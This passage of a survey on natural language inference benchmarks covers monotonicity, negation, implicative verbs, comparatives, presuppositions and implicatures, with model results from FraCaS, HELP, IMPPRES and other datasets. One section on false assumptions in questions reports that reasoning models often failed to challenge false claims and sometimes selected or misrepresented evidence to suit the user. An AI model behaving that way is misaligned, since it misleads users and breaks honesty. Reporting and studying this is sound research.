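**Most** is upward in its predicate: if most delegates finished the report on time, most delegates finished it. It is neither upward nor downward in its noun. Suppose four of ten delegates are Irish. If only three delegates finished, all of them Irish, then most Irish delegates finished but most delegates did not, so the noun is not upward. If only the six other delegates finished, then most delegates finished but no Irish delegate did, so the noun is not downward.

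| Determiner | Noun | Predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Some | Upward | Upward |
| No | Downward | Downward |
| Every | Downward | Upward |
| Most | Neither | Upward |

Some determiners have no agreed entry in such a table. In FraCaS, "Many British delegates obtained interesting results from the survey" does not entail the same sentence without "British", which makes sense if "many" means a large proportion. But "Few committee members are from southern Europe" does entail "Few female committee members are from southern Europe", which requires "few" to mean a small number. (If a committee of 100 has five members from southern Europe, who are also its only women, then few members are from southern Europe but all of the women are.) MacCartney points out the inconsistency and calls the answer about "many" dubious, because he takes the word to mean a large number. Logic can determine a label only after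 the meanings of the words are fixed, so the guidelines for a dataset should either define "many" and "few" or exclude items whose labels depend on which meaning is used.

### Reversing the direction twice

Words such as "no" and "if" reverse the direction of the positions they govern, and one can occur inside the other. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *HELP*, give the example "If there are no boys dancing happily, the party might be canceled". To find out whether "boys" can become more general or more specific, a reader can work outwards from the word:

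1. Inside the clause "there are no boys dancing happily", the word "no" makes the position of "boys" downward. If there are no boys dancing happily, there are no schoolboys dancing happily.
2. The whole clause is the condition of an "if" sentence, and conditions are also downward. "If it rains, the party might be cancelled" entails "If it rains heavily, the party might be cancelled".
3. The second reversal undoes the first, so the position of "boys" is upward again. The sentence entails "If there are no people dancing happily, the party might be cancelled".

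The conclusion follows because if no people are dancing happily, then no boys are either, so by the original sentence the party might be cancelled. Replacing "boys" with "schoolboys" would not be valid, because some older boys might be dancing happily even when no schoolboys are, and the original sentence does not cover that case.

In general, an even number of reversals leaves a position upward and an odd number makes it downward. Dataset designers can easily produce harder items by adding reversals, since a system that has learned only that "no" allows extra detail will fail when "if" comes before it.

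The rule treats "if" as logicians often do, but everyday conditionals do not always follow it. "If you strike this match, it will light" does not entail "If you strike this match under water, it will light". Anyone who generates labels for conditionals by rule therefore needs a person to check for such exceptions.

### HELP and MED

Yanaka and colleagues built HELP because the large NLI datasets rarely contain downward inferences and FraCaS is too small to train a neural network. They started from sentences in the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection annotated in detail for grammar and meaning. A program found words such as "every", "no" and "if", and worked out the direction of each position. It then removed a phrase or replaced a word with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The direction of the position determined the label. They also swapped premise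 and hypothesis to make more pairs, which they labelled neutral. HELP has about 36,000 pairs, of which about 21,000 are downward.

Automatic replacement produced some odd sentences. "If there's no water, there's no whisky" became "If there's no facility, there's no whisky", presumably because one WordNet sense of "water" is a water supply, which is a kind of facility. When Yanaka and colleagues checked 500 pairs by hand, they judged 146 unnatural. They kept such pairs because they meant HELP for training. Unnatural pairs would be a more serious problem in a test set, where a model might answer wrongly only because the sentence made no sense.

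In the experiments, BERT, a leading language model of the time, reached 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI after training on it. On the 30 downward items in GLUE's diagnostic set, the same model scored −0.675, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is wrong every time. It had probably learned from MultiNLI that removing detail gives a valid inference and adding detail does not, but the reverse is true in downward positions. Training on HELP as well raised the score to 0.298 and left accuracy on MultiNLI almost unchanged, at 84.4%. An existing set of 500,000 artificial sentence pairs with several quantifiers helped much less, despite being more than ten times as large as HELP. Yanaka and colleagues attribute the difference to HELP's use of word replacements.

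But extra data did not help everywhere. BERT's score on disjunction ("or") rose only from −0.061 to −0.041. All three models in the study failed on 68 problems from GLUE and FraCaS, including the step from "He is either in London or in Paris" to "He is in London". In 44 of the 68, every word of the hypothesis was in the premise, yet the hypothesis did not follow. HELP contains about 21,000 problems in which word overlap is misleading in this way or the reverse, so a shortage of such examples does not seem to fully explain the failures.

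Yanaka also led MED, a monotonicity test set from the same year. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) reports that models tested on it tended to overfit their training data and still mishandled negation. A later study in Dutch found the same.

In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 on 200 MED pairs without giving them examples. Half of the pairs were entailments, such as dropping "blue and purple" from a sentence about pansies that somebody planted. The other half were neutral, such as going from "Susan made a dress for Jill" to "Susan made a long dress for Jill". The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored highest on the entailments, at 70%, but got no more than 56% of the neutral pairs right. The March version got 88% of the neutral pairs right but did worse on the entailments.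 The update had therefore changed which answer GPT-4 favoured, so a test containing only entailments would have shown a clear improvement, and one containing only neutral pairs a clear decline. People got about 98% right across all the tests in the study.

### Kinds of negation

FraCaS has no section on negation, although negative sentences occur throughout it. In the adjective section, for example, "Fido is not a small animal" does not entail "Fido is a large animal", because Fido may be medium-sized.

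In their *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena*, AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) list three distinctions that linguists make between kinds of negation:

- **Verbal or non-verbal.** The negation belongs to the verb in "Smith did not sign anything" but not in "Smith signed nothing".
- **Analytic or synthetic.** The negation may be a separate word with no other job, such as "not", or part of a word that also does something else, such as "nobody" or "never".
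- **Clausal or sub-clausal.** The negation may apply to the whole clause, as in "No delegate chaired the meeting", or only to part of it, as in "A delegate with no experience chaired the meeting".

A dataset should include different wordings of the same denial, because a system ought to recognise that "Smith did not sign anything" and "Smith signed nothing" have the same consequences. The contrast between clausal and sub-clausal negation matters more for the label, because it changes what follows. "A delegate with no experience chaired the meeting" is a positive statement about the meeting, as shown by its natural tag question, which is "didn't she?" and not "did she?". It entails "A delegate chaired the meeting", and a system that treats any negative word as a sign of contradiction will get this wrong.

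A sentence with sub-clausal negation also has positions of both kinds, because "no" reverses the direction of inference only inside its own phrase. In the same example, "delegate" can become the more general "person", while "experience" can become the more specific "management experience".

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduces NaN-NLI, a test suite for this kind of negation. Each premise contains a negation that covers only part of a clause, and small edits to the premise produce hypotheses that reflect different interpretations of it. The edits include adding, deleting or moving the negative word, changing a number or quantifier, and removing a clause. Besides one of the usual three labels, each item has tags for the type of negation and the edit, so a researcher can see, for example, whether a model fails only when the negative word moves. The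 language models that Truong and colleagues tested did worse on NaN-NLI than on earlier tests of negation.

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, tested more recent models in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. They paired hypotheses from SNLI and from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with versions in which the main verb was negated, or its negation removed if it already had one. They excluded neutral items, so exactly one hypothesis in each pair followed from the premise. One of their measures was how often a model gave opposite answers to the two hypotheses, since a model that gave the same answer to both had to be wrong about one.

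Larger models did better on this measure. The smallest version of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave opposite answers for 38% to 65% of pairs, depending on the dataset and language. The 72-billion-parameter version did so for 70% to 93%, and the largest Llama 3 model for 79% to 95%. A 2023 study had found that size made almost no difference. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that the choice of models and their additional training may explain the disagreement. Differences between the four languages were not statistically significant.

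These results are encouraging for the simplest kind of negation, in which "not" attaches to the main verb and reverses the answer. We cannot extend them to sub-clausal negation, where adding "no" often leaves the answer unchanged, or to neutral items. If a sentence leaves open whether Smith signed the contract, it also leaves open whether she did not, so a model that switches its answer whenever it sees "not" would get one of the two items wrong.

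### Verbs that commit the speaker

Some verbs indicate whether the event they introduce took place. FraCaS has problems on "managed to", "tried to", "knew" and "believed", but none on "failed to". The table covers a wider range of verbs, using the example of Smith signing a contract. The last column applies when "not" is added to the main verb, as in "Smith did not manage to sign the contract".

| Premise | Did she sign? | With the main verb negated |
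|---|---|---|
| Smith managed to sign the contract | Yes | No |
| Smith failed to sign the contract | No | Yes |
| Smith was forced to sign the contract | Yes | Open |
| Smith refused to sign the contract | No | Open |
| Smith tried to sign the contract | Open | Open |
| Smith believed that she had signed the contract | Open | Open |
| Smith knew that she had signed the contract | Yes | Yes |

The last column separates verbs that look alike in the middle one. "Managed to", "was forced to" and "knew" all show that she signed, but they behave differently after "not". If Smith was not forced to sign, she may have signed willingly. "Did not know" still implies that she signed, because "know" takes the fact for granted, as the next section explains. If a dataset contained only positive sentences, a system could answer correctly by associating these verbs with "yes", without understanding them.

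A single problem in the original covered "believed", "said", "denied", "feared" and "hoped". MacCartney kept only "believed" in his version, which makes the problem easier to process automatically, but a system can now pass it without handling "denied" correctly.

Seven of the thirteen problems on attitudes concern "see". "Smith saw Jones sign the contract" entails that Jones signed it, but not that Smith saw everything that was true of Jones at the time, such as his heart beating. Similarly, people do not believe everything that follows from what they believe.

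Basmov and colleagues put phrases such as "I hope" and "They believe" before the premises of entailments, which should change the answer from entailment to neutral. They also used phrases such as "She realized that", which should leave the answer unchanged. With an ordinary prompt, an early version of ChatGPT treated both kinds of phrase as evidence for entailment. When told to reason step by step, it treated both as evidence against it. Adverbs caused similar difficulty. For example, "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" does not entail that they were inhabiting it. The best model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, got only 70% of such pairs right, and the others got between about 5% and 38%. Adverbs such as "allegedly" therefore belong with these verbs in an inventory.

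### Comparatives

A comparative gives the order of two things on a scale, but usually not their position on it. In a FraCaS example, one computer is faster than another, but it does not follow that either is fast. If we add the premise that the slower computer is fast, it follows that the faster one is fast too. If we instead add that the faster one is fast, it does not follow that the slower one is.

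Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, turned the comparatives section of a Japanese dataset based on FraCaS into templates, then filled them with different names, adjectives and numbers. This produced 4,304 problems, about 60 from each template. One correct answer on a FraCaS problem isn't enough to tell whether a model knows the pattern or was just lucky with those words, but answers to 60 versions make it possible to tell.

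In tests in May and June 2025, GPT-4o was the most accurate of the language models, ahead of several versions of Llama and of Swallow, a version of Llama with additional training on Japanese. Every model's accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt. The models often inferred "Taro is heavy" from "Taro is heavier than Hanako", perhaps because the two sentences share so many words.

The models also had trouble where Japanese differs from English. In English, "Taro is heavier than Jiro or Saburo" can mean that he is heavier than both, and FraCaS answers a similar problem with "Yes, on one reading of the premise". The Japanese sentence does not have that reading, so it leaves open whether Taro is heavier than Jiro, but the Llama and Swallow models tended to answer yes. The Japanese comparative *izyoo-ni* also presupposes that the person used for comparison is heavy. GPT-4o got only about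 5% of the problems with this property right, even after seeing a solved example from the same template. Asking it to first write out the meaning in logical notation raised this to 23%. An inventory for a new language therefore needs its own linguistic analysis as well as translated items.

Solved examples in a prompt can also distort a test. When Mikami and colleagues showed the models a closely related problem with a different answer, GPT-4o still did slightly better than with no example, but Llama did worse and Swallow much worse. So part of Swallow's improvement with matching examples may have come from copying the answer.

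### Scores for each label

Even a separate score for each phenomenon can be misleading if it combines the labels. Noble and colleagues asked Zephyr, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, to label sentence pairs directly, and then to write the sentences as logical formulas before labelling the pairs. They chose Zephyr for its public training data rather than its performance. Each cell of the table gives the percentage correct when the model answered directly, followed by the percentage correct when it wrote formulas first.

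| Phenomenon | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | 77.6 → 71.4 | 73.7 → 94.9 | 6.8 → 17.5 |
| Conditionals | 48.4 → 74.7 | 0.0 → 54.7 | 50.9 → 43.6 |
| Negation | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.6 → 60.0 | 36.5 → 90.4 |
| Quantifiers | 70.0 → 72.2 | 3.5 → 82.5 | 96.9 → 29.2 |

Writing formulas raises the model's accuracy on quantifiers from about 57% to 61% if the three labels count equally, but the model goes from missing almost every contradiction to finding most of them, and from recognising nearly all neutral pairs to missing most. Noble and colleagues think that writing formulas led the model to predict logical relations where there were none. On negation, it never recognised an entailment with either method, so it may have avoided that label when a negative word appeared. On monotonicity, where the data had only two labels, it got 58.3% of entailments and 34.8%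 of the other pairs right when answering directly.

The small size of some test sections is another difficulty. In Yanaka and colleagues' experiments, training on HELP raised BERT's accuracy on the quantifier section of FraCaS from 65% to 68.8%, a gain of only three problems out of 80. Researchers still use FraCaS. *COLE* (2025), a collection of French tests for language models, includes a French version of it and a separate set on quantifiers.

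The models in these studies are all far weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, so their scores are better evidence about how to design a test than about what language models can now do. A test should include every label that a phenomenon can produce, with enough items under each label to measure it.

### What FraCaS leaves out

Cooper and colleagues stated that their list omits the great majority of inference patterns. Some of the omitted patterns involve phenomena that appear in FraCaS only in problems written to test something else.

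Conditionals are one example. In one FraCaS ellipsis problem, "Bill wrote a report" follows from "If John wrote a report, then Bill did too" and "John wrote a report". No FraCaS problem tests whether a system makes the tempting mistake of concluding that John wrote a report because Bill did, or whether it can conclude that John wrote no report if Bill wrote none. A section on conditionals should contain all three patterns, as well as sentences such as "If John had written a report, Bill would have written one too", which suggests that John did not.

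Modality has no section either. One ellipsis problem depends on the fact that a person who needs to buy a car may not buy one, but no set of problems systematically contrasts sentences like "Smith may have left" and "Smith must have left". Modality matters especially for contradiction, because "Smith left" conflicts with "Smith did not leave", whereas "Smith may have left" is compatible with "Smith may not have left". Conditionals, modality and negation each deserve a section because they change the inferences that other parts of a sentence allow.

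Argument alternations are different ways of arranging the participants in an event. "Gary gave John a dollar" and "Gary gave a dollar to John" are equivalent, but some alternations allow inference in only one direction. "The storm broke the window" entails "The window broke", which does not entail that a storm broke it. FraCaS contains the occasional passive, such as the inference from "Mary used her workstation" to "Mary's workstation was used", but has no section on alternations. GLUE's later diagnostic set has a tag for them, and AL Jallad and colleagues report that its Arabic counterpart, ALUE, divides them into five types, including passives and changes between a verb and a noun ("they destroyed the city", "their destruction of the city"). These items are fairly easy to write because designers can produce them by applying rules to ordinary sentences.

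Generic statements describe what is typical of a group and allow exceptions. Two problems from Cooper and colleagues share the premises that university graduates make poor stock-market traders and that Smith is a graduate. It follows that Smith is *likely* to make a poor trader, but not that Smith *will* make one. They offer only a few such examples because, they explain, it is poorly understood when a statement is read as generic. The Smith problems suggest a way to handle the uncertain inferences discussed earlier. If the hypothesis contains "likely", annotators can judge whether that weaker claim follows without choosing a probability threshold for the label.

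Discourse relations connect one sentence to the next, for example as a cause or an explanation. In "Smith lost some files. They were destroyed when her hard disk crashed," the crash is mentioned second, but a reader understands that it happened first and caused the loss. FraCaS includes this example, but without a question or an answer. Cooper and colleagues comment that such interpretations depend on general knowledge and on a theory of how actions cause events. This helps explain why they are hard to test when the premises are supposed to contain all the information needed.

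That restriction also excludes most inferences that need facts about the world, but it makes failures easier to interpret. If a system is given "A Swede won a Nobel prize" and "Every Swede is a Scandinavian" and does not conclude that a Scandinavian won a Nobel prize, missing knowledge about Swedes cannot be the cause. A dataset could keep this advantage and still test knowledge by including each such item twice, with and without the second premise. A system that draws the conclusion only when given both premises lacks the fact about Swedes, while one that fails in both cases has a problem with the inference itself.

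## Do presuppositions and implicatures count?

Someone who hears "Some students passed" will usually conclude that not all of them did, but it is unclear which label the hypothesis "Not all students passed" should have. Under the strict definition of entailment it is neutral, because "some" means "at least one", so the premise is true even if everybody passed. Under the looser RTE definition it could be an entailment, since most readers would infer it. It could also have its own label because it is what linguists call an implicature, something the speaker suggests without saying.

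"Theo's wife hates sonnets" raises a different problem because it entails "Theo has a wife", and its negation, "Theo's wife doesn't hate sonnets", apparently does too. In classical logic, a sentence that follows from both a premise and its negation cannot be false, but Theo could be single. "Theo has a wife" is a presupposition, which the speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes the philosopher P. F. Strawson's solution, in which one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. If Theo has no wife, "Theo's wife hates sonnets" is neither true nor false.

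### Tests for telling them apart

"Theo's wife read some of the sonnets" supports an entailment, a presupposition and an implicature. We can tell them apart by turning the sentence into a question and by checking whether the speaker can take the inference back.

| Inference | Kind | Does it survive in "Did Theo's wife read some of the sonnets?" | Can the speaker take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo's wife read something | Entailment | No | No |
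| Theo has a wife | Presupposition | Yes | No |
| She did not read all of the sonnets | Implicature | No | Yes ("in fact, she read them all") |

Negation, "maybe" and "if" can replace the question in the first test, and it is safer to try several. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" doesn't. Someone who tested only negation might wrongly classify this inference as an ordinary presupposition.

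Many common expressions trigger presuppositions. "Smith stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke, and "It was Smith who signed" presupposes that somebody signed. Verbs such as "know", clauses with "before", and phrases with "the" or a possessive also trigger presuppositions.

A speaker can sometimes cancel a presupposition if the trigger is inside a larger construction. "Theo's wife didn't read the sonnets, because Theo has no wife" is odd but not contradictory. Even "did not know", which normally implies that the clause after it is true, has exceptions. In 2008 the American general Dan McNeill said, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive." He was not taking for granted that Omar was alive, because then he would have known it and his sentence would have been false.

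Inferences can also depend on which words the speaker stresses. "If the examiner finds out that you copied the essay, I will have to report it" suggests that you copied it much more strongly when the stress is on "finds out" than when it is on "copied". Written premises rarely mark stress, so two careful annotators can disagree about such an item.

### Why "some" suggests "not all"

"Some" and "all" form a scale on which "all" is the stronger word, so linguists call the step from "some" to "not all" a scalar implicature. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. As van Tiel, in *Approaches to scalar inferences*, sets it out, the listener reasons roughly as follows:

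1. The speaker said that some students passed, although "All students passed" would have been more informative.
2. A cooperative speaker would have given the more informative statement if she believed it, so she does not believe that all of them passed.
3. If she knows all the results, she must believe that not all of them passed.

The last step fails if the speaker is a teacher who has marked only half the exams. NLI items rarely indicate who is speaking or what that person knows, so annotators have to guess.

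In a rival theory, "not all" is part of the sentence's meaning, because the sentence can contain a silent word similar to "only" and so mean "Only some students passed". The two theories can lead to different labels. Take the premise "Every student solved some of the problems" and the hypothesis "One student solved all of the problems". Grice's reasoning shows only that not every student solved them all, so the hypothesis is neutral. With a silent "only" next to "some", each student solved some but not all, so the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Van Tiel concludes that the evidence still favours a broadly Gricean explanation, but finds sentences of this kind especially challenging for it.

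### The proviso problem

Linguists say that a presupposition "projects" if it survives when its trigger is part of a larger sentence. The presupposition that Theo has a wife does not project from "If Theo is married, his wife hates sonnets", so a theory has to explain why presuppositions project from some conditionals but not others.

Satisfaction theories, which Lauri Karttunen and Irene Heim developed in the 1970s and 1980s, check each presupposition against the information available at the point where it arises. For "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", the procedure is:

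1. Start with all the situations that the conversation has left open.
2. Keep only those in which Theo hates sonnets, because the second half of the sentence is about these.
3. Require Theo to have a wife in every situation that remains. Nothing follows about the situations discarded in step 2.

The sentence therefore presupposes only that *if* Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. In general, if B presupposes p, then "If A, then B" presupposes "if A, then p". This works well for "If Theo is married", where the presupposition is that he has a wife if he is married, which tells the listener nothing new.

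But people who hear the sentence about sonnets simply conclude that Theo has a wife. Bart Geurts named this mismatch the proviso problem in 1996. The conditional version is sometimes right, though. "If Theo is a scuba diver, he will bring his wet suit" can suggest only that he has a wet suit if he dives, whereas "If Theo is in a generous mood, he will bring his wet suit" suggests that he has one. Structure alone cannot explain the difference, because the two sentences have the same structure.

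In Gerald Gazdar's theory, by contrast, presuppositions survive unless they conflict with something else the sentence conveys. "If Theo is married" implies that the speaker doesn't know whether he is, which cancels the presupposition that he has a wife. Nothing cancels it in the sonnet sentence, so the theory gives the answer people prefer. However, nothing cancels the wet suit presupposition in the scuba sentence, so the theory seems to predict too strong a presupposition there. Winter argues in *On Presupposition Projection with Trivalent Connectives* that a logic with three truth values can avoid the proviso problem.

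Gazdar's theory supports the label entailment for the hypothesis "Theo has a wife", while the presupposition that satisfaction theories assign supports only neutral. Satisfaction theorists accept that listeners infer that Theo has a wife, but attribute the inference to accommodation, in which listeners adjust their background assumptions to make sense of what they hear. A designer who wants to know what readers would infer can therefore ask them without first deciding which theory is correct.

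### IMPPRES

For *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) built a diagnostic set of about 25,500 sentence pairs that test presuppositions and implicatures. Linguists wrote sentence templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items marked with grammatical features. The sentences are usually grammatical but can be strange, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta". Jeretič and colleagues advise against training on the set because a model could learn the templates' regularities.

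The implicature items cover "some" and "all", "or" and "and", "can" and "have to", numbers, adjectives such as "good" and "excellent", and verbs such as "run" and "sprint". Each group of 12 pairs contains six controls and six test pairs. The controls are plain contradictions such as "all" and "none", while each test pair has two labels. The table illustrates the test pairs with sentences about students.

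| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some students passed | Not all students passed | Neutral | Entailment |
| Not all students passed | Some students passed | Neutral | Entailment |
| Some students passed | All students passed | Neutral | Contradiction |
| All students passed | Some students passed | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Not all students passed | No students passed | Neutral | Contradiction |
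| No students passed | Not all students passed | Entailment | Contradiction |

The pragmatic labels for "all" followed by "some", and for "no" followed by "not all", are less convincing than the others. They require the reader to add an implicature to the hypothesis, which nobody has asserted in an NLI item. A reader could, without contradiction, infer "not all" from a speaker's "some" and still accept that if all the students passed, some did.

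The presupposition items come in groups of 19. Fifteen pair five versions of a trigger sentence with three hypotheses. The trigger sentence might be "Jo's cat yawned", and the other versions turn it into a negation, a question, a possibility or a condition. For all five, "Jo has a cat" is an entailment, "Jo doesn't have a cat" a contradiction and "Amy has a cat" neutral. The other four items are controls, which test whether a model wrongly treats, for example, "Did Jo's cat yawn?" as entailing "Jo's cat yawned". Without them, a model that ignored question marks would appear to handle projection correctly.

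Jeretič and colleagues tested three models trained on MultiNLI, which contains very few clear examples of presupposition or implicature. Only BERT passed the implicature controls. On "some" and "all", it gave the pragmatic label 55% of the time, the logical label 36% of the time, and neither 9% of the time. It gave more pragmatic answers when "some" was in the premise, as one would expect if implicatures belong to what the speaker said. It treated the words on most other scales, such as "good" and "excellent", as synonyms, so those results don't show whether it draws implicatures.

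BERT always predicted the presupposition that Jo has a cat, but almost never predicted that "Both flowers that bloomed died" implies that exactly two flowers bloomed. In the groups where it passed the relevant checks, it identified at least 80% of the presuppositions that projected, but a much simpler model that ignores word order identified at least 90%. In IMPPRES, a trigger anywhere in the sentence is enough to produce the presupposition, so a model can succeed without analysing the sentence's structure. A harder test would include sentences such as "If Jo has a cat, Jo's cat yawned", where the presupposition that Jo has a cat does not project.

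### Testing the proviso problem

In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) turned the proviso problem into an NLI task. They took 900 conditionals with "again" or a possessive from an earlier dataset, CONFER, and edited them to produce about 8,500 pairs. Each pair has two labels. The label based on human interpretation is usually entailment, and the one based on satisfaction theories is always neutral. The researchers tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older models already trained on MultiNLI, and versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters.

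Without further training, RoBERTa and DeBERTa matched the human label on all 900 original pairs, but a program that always answered "entailment" would have done equally well because all 900 are entailments. The edited pairs were more informative. "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his garment" does not show that Matt has a wetsuit, and "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again" does not show that she has watched Star Wars. The models recognised only 24% to 52% of such pairs as neutral. After training on CONFER, they all scored below 4% on the ones with "again". Azin and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the position of the trigger phrase rather than its meaning.

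The labels are open to question. The dataset marks "John has a wetsuit" as entailed by a sentence about what John will bring if he is a scuba diver, but sentences of this type can plausibly be read as presupposing only that he has a wetsuit if he is a scuba diver. Llama and Gemma were also asked whether the hypothesis "must" be true, while the human labels reflect what people ordinarily infer. A model that answered "neutral" might therefore have followed the instructions correctly.

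*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also led by Tara Azin, collected new judgements from 120 English speakers. They read 90 sentences and rated how likely each presupposition was to be true, from 0 to 7. The sentences varied in how common the presupposed possession was, from a smartphone to a Rolex, and in how relevant the condition was to having it. Half of the design added a line of background, such as the city a person came from. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B rated the same sentences and explained their ratings.

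Without background, people's ratings averaged about 5.3 for common possessions with a relevant condition, such as a smartphone that Alex will take notes on if he is a student. Ratings were lower for rare possessions and for irrelevant conditions, and especially low when both applied. The drop for irrelevant conditions is surprising if they lead listeners to the unconditional presupposition, which should make listeners more confident that the person has the item. Perhaps people found sentences like "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit" so odd that they trusted them less. GPT-5's ratings, by contrast, averaged higher for irrelevant conditions (6.53) than for relevant ones (5.83).

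Qwen's ratings correlated most strongly with the human ratings, though only modestly (0.25 without background and 0.38 with it), and GPT-5's did not correlate significantly. The ranking reversed when another model judged the explanations against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. With background, GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria and Qwen met 39%. Azin and colleagues suggest that Qwen matched people through surface patterns, but they acknowledge another explanation, which is that the checklist assumes satisfaction theories and people may not reason that way.

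### Two readings of "if"

If someone says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" and Paul does not mow it, most people read "if" as "only if" and conclude that he won't get the money. The sentence doesn't strictly imply this, because he could still earn €50 by cooking dinner. From "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", people often conclude instead that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Linguists call this second kind of sentence a biscuit conditional, after a well-known example about biscuits.

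*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested both inferences with 313 people and 25 language models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical items, the condition was false, and the question was whether the second half of the sentence was true. People gave the "only if" answer, that Paul did not get the money, more than 88% of the time. They said there was pizza 57% of the time.

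Most of the models applied one rule to both types of sentence. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed strict logic, in which the consequence can be either true or false when the condition is false. Eight others read every "if" as "only if", which gave the expected answer about the lawn but not about the pizza. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 97% on sentences like the lawn one and 17% on sentences like the pizza one. Results differed little between languages, or between models designed for reasoning and other models.

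Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle the logic of conditionals but lack human-like pragmatic reasoning. The lawn and pizza items support this for the eight models that always chose "only if", because people distinguish between the two. The evidence against the other twelve is weaker. They answered according to the strict meaning, which the scoring counted as an error, but the same scoring would have marked 43% of human answers on the pizza items wrong.

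### Thinking makes "some" more literal

Users can often control how many intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, used this to test the same model with different amounts of thinking. A typical item presented the sentence "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the pragmatic reading and "no" the literal one. Many of the items came from IMPPRES.

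Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often a model chose the pragmatic reading.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7 (not significant) | −22.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 (not significant) |

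DeepSeek-V4 also became more pragmatic about "some", by 8.9 points in its Pro version and 16.9 in its Flash version. The result for Claude depended on the answer format. Thinking made Claude more literal when it had to choose whether the implicature follows, conflicts or is left open, instead of answering yes or no.

To find out when the change happens, Kou and colleagues cut off models' reasoning at different points and made them answer right away. Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic reading of "some" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (short pieces of text), and 1% after it finished reasoning. Its reasoning typically raised the implicature early and rejected it later. Qwen3-32B's rate fell later too, but without rising first.

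More thinking did not make the models worse at pragmatics in general. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 22.2 points on presuppositions and by 17.5 on one set of indirect answers to questions. The change for "some" and "or" is therefore better described as a change of interpretation than as a loss of ability. With more thinking, these models would seem to get worse on a dataset that recorded only the pragmatic label and better on one that recorded only the logical label.

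### False assumptions in questions

Recognising what a question assumes matters in practice, because a chatbot that overlooks a false assumption may reinforce it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. For each claim, they used five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with little or no reasoning and with more.

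Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five kinds of query, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded evidence. In 43% of 240 failures analysed by hand, all from two of the models, the model had selected or misrepresented evidence to suit the user.

"Presupposition" has a broader meaning here than in linguistics. It covers any belief the user seems to hold, whether or not a particular word triggers it. The results don't show whether a model missed the assumption or noticed it and went along with it. An NLI item with the user's query as the premise and the assumption as the hypothesis could distinguish these cases. If a model labels the assumption correctly but still writes the article, its problem is with honesty or knowledge, not inference.

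### Exclude them, label them separately or record both readings?

A designer could leave out presuppositions and implicatures to keep the labels simple. That is reasonable for a small test of logic, where the instructions can state that "some" means "at least one, possibly all". It is impractical for ordinary text because possessives, "the" and "some" trigger these inferences and are very common. If the guidelines don't mention implicatures, annotators will still draw them, but inconsistently.

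A tag can record what triggers a presupposition or implicature without replacing any of the three usual labels. Adding "presupposed" as a label would hide correct entailments, since "Theo's wife hates sonnets" entails that Theo has a wife. Adding "implicated" would force annotators to separate what a sentence means from what a speaker suggests, and the theories of "some" disagree about how to do that.

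Recording both readings, as IMPPRES does for implicatures, seems best for a general inventory. Each item would have a strict label, a label for what readers usually conclude, and a tag.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict label | Ordinary label | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some students passed | Not all students passed | Neutral | Entailment | Scalar implicature |
| Theo's wife hates sonnets | Theo has a wife | Entailment | Entailment | Presupposition |
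| If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife | Theo has a wife | Disputed | Entailment | Presupposition in a conditional |
| If Theo is married, his wife hates sonnets | Theo has a wife | Neutral | Neutral | Presupposition in a conditional |
| Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn. He did not mow it. | Paul did not get €50 | Neutral | Entailment | "If" read as "only if" |

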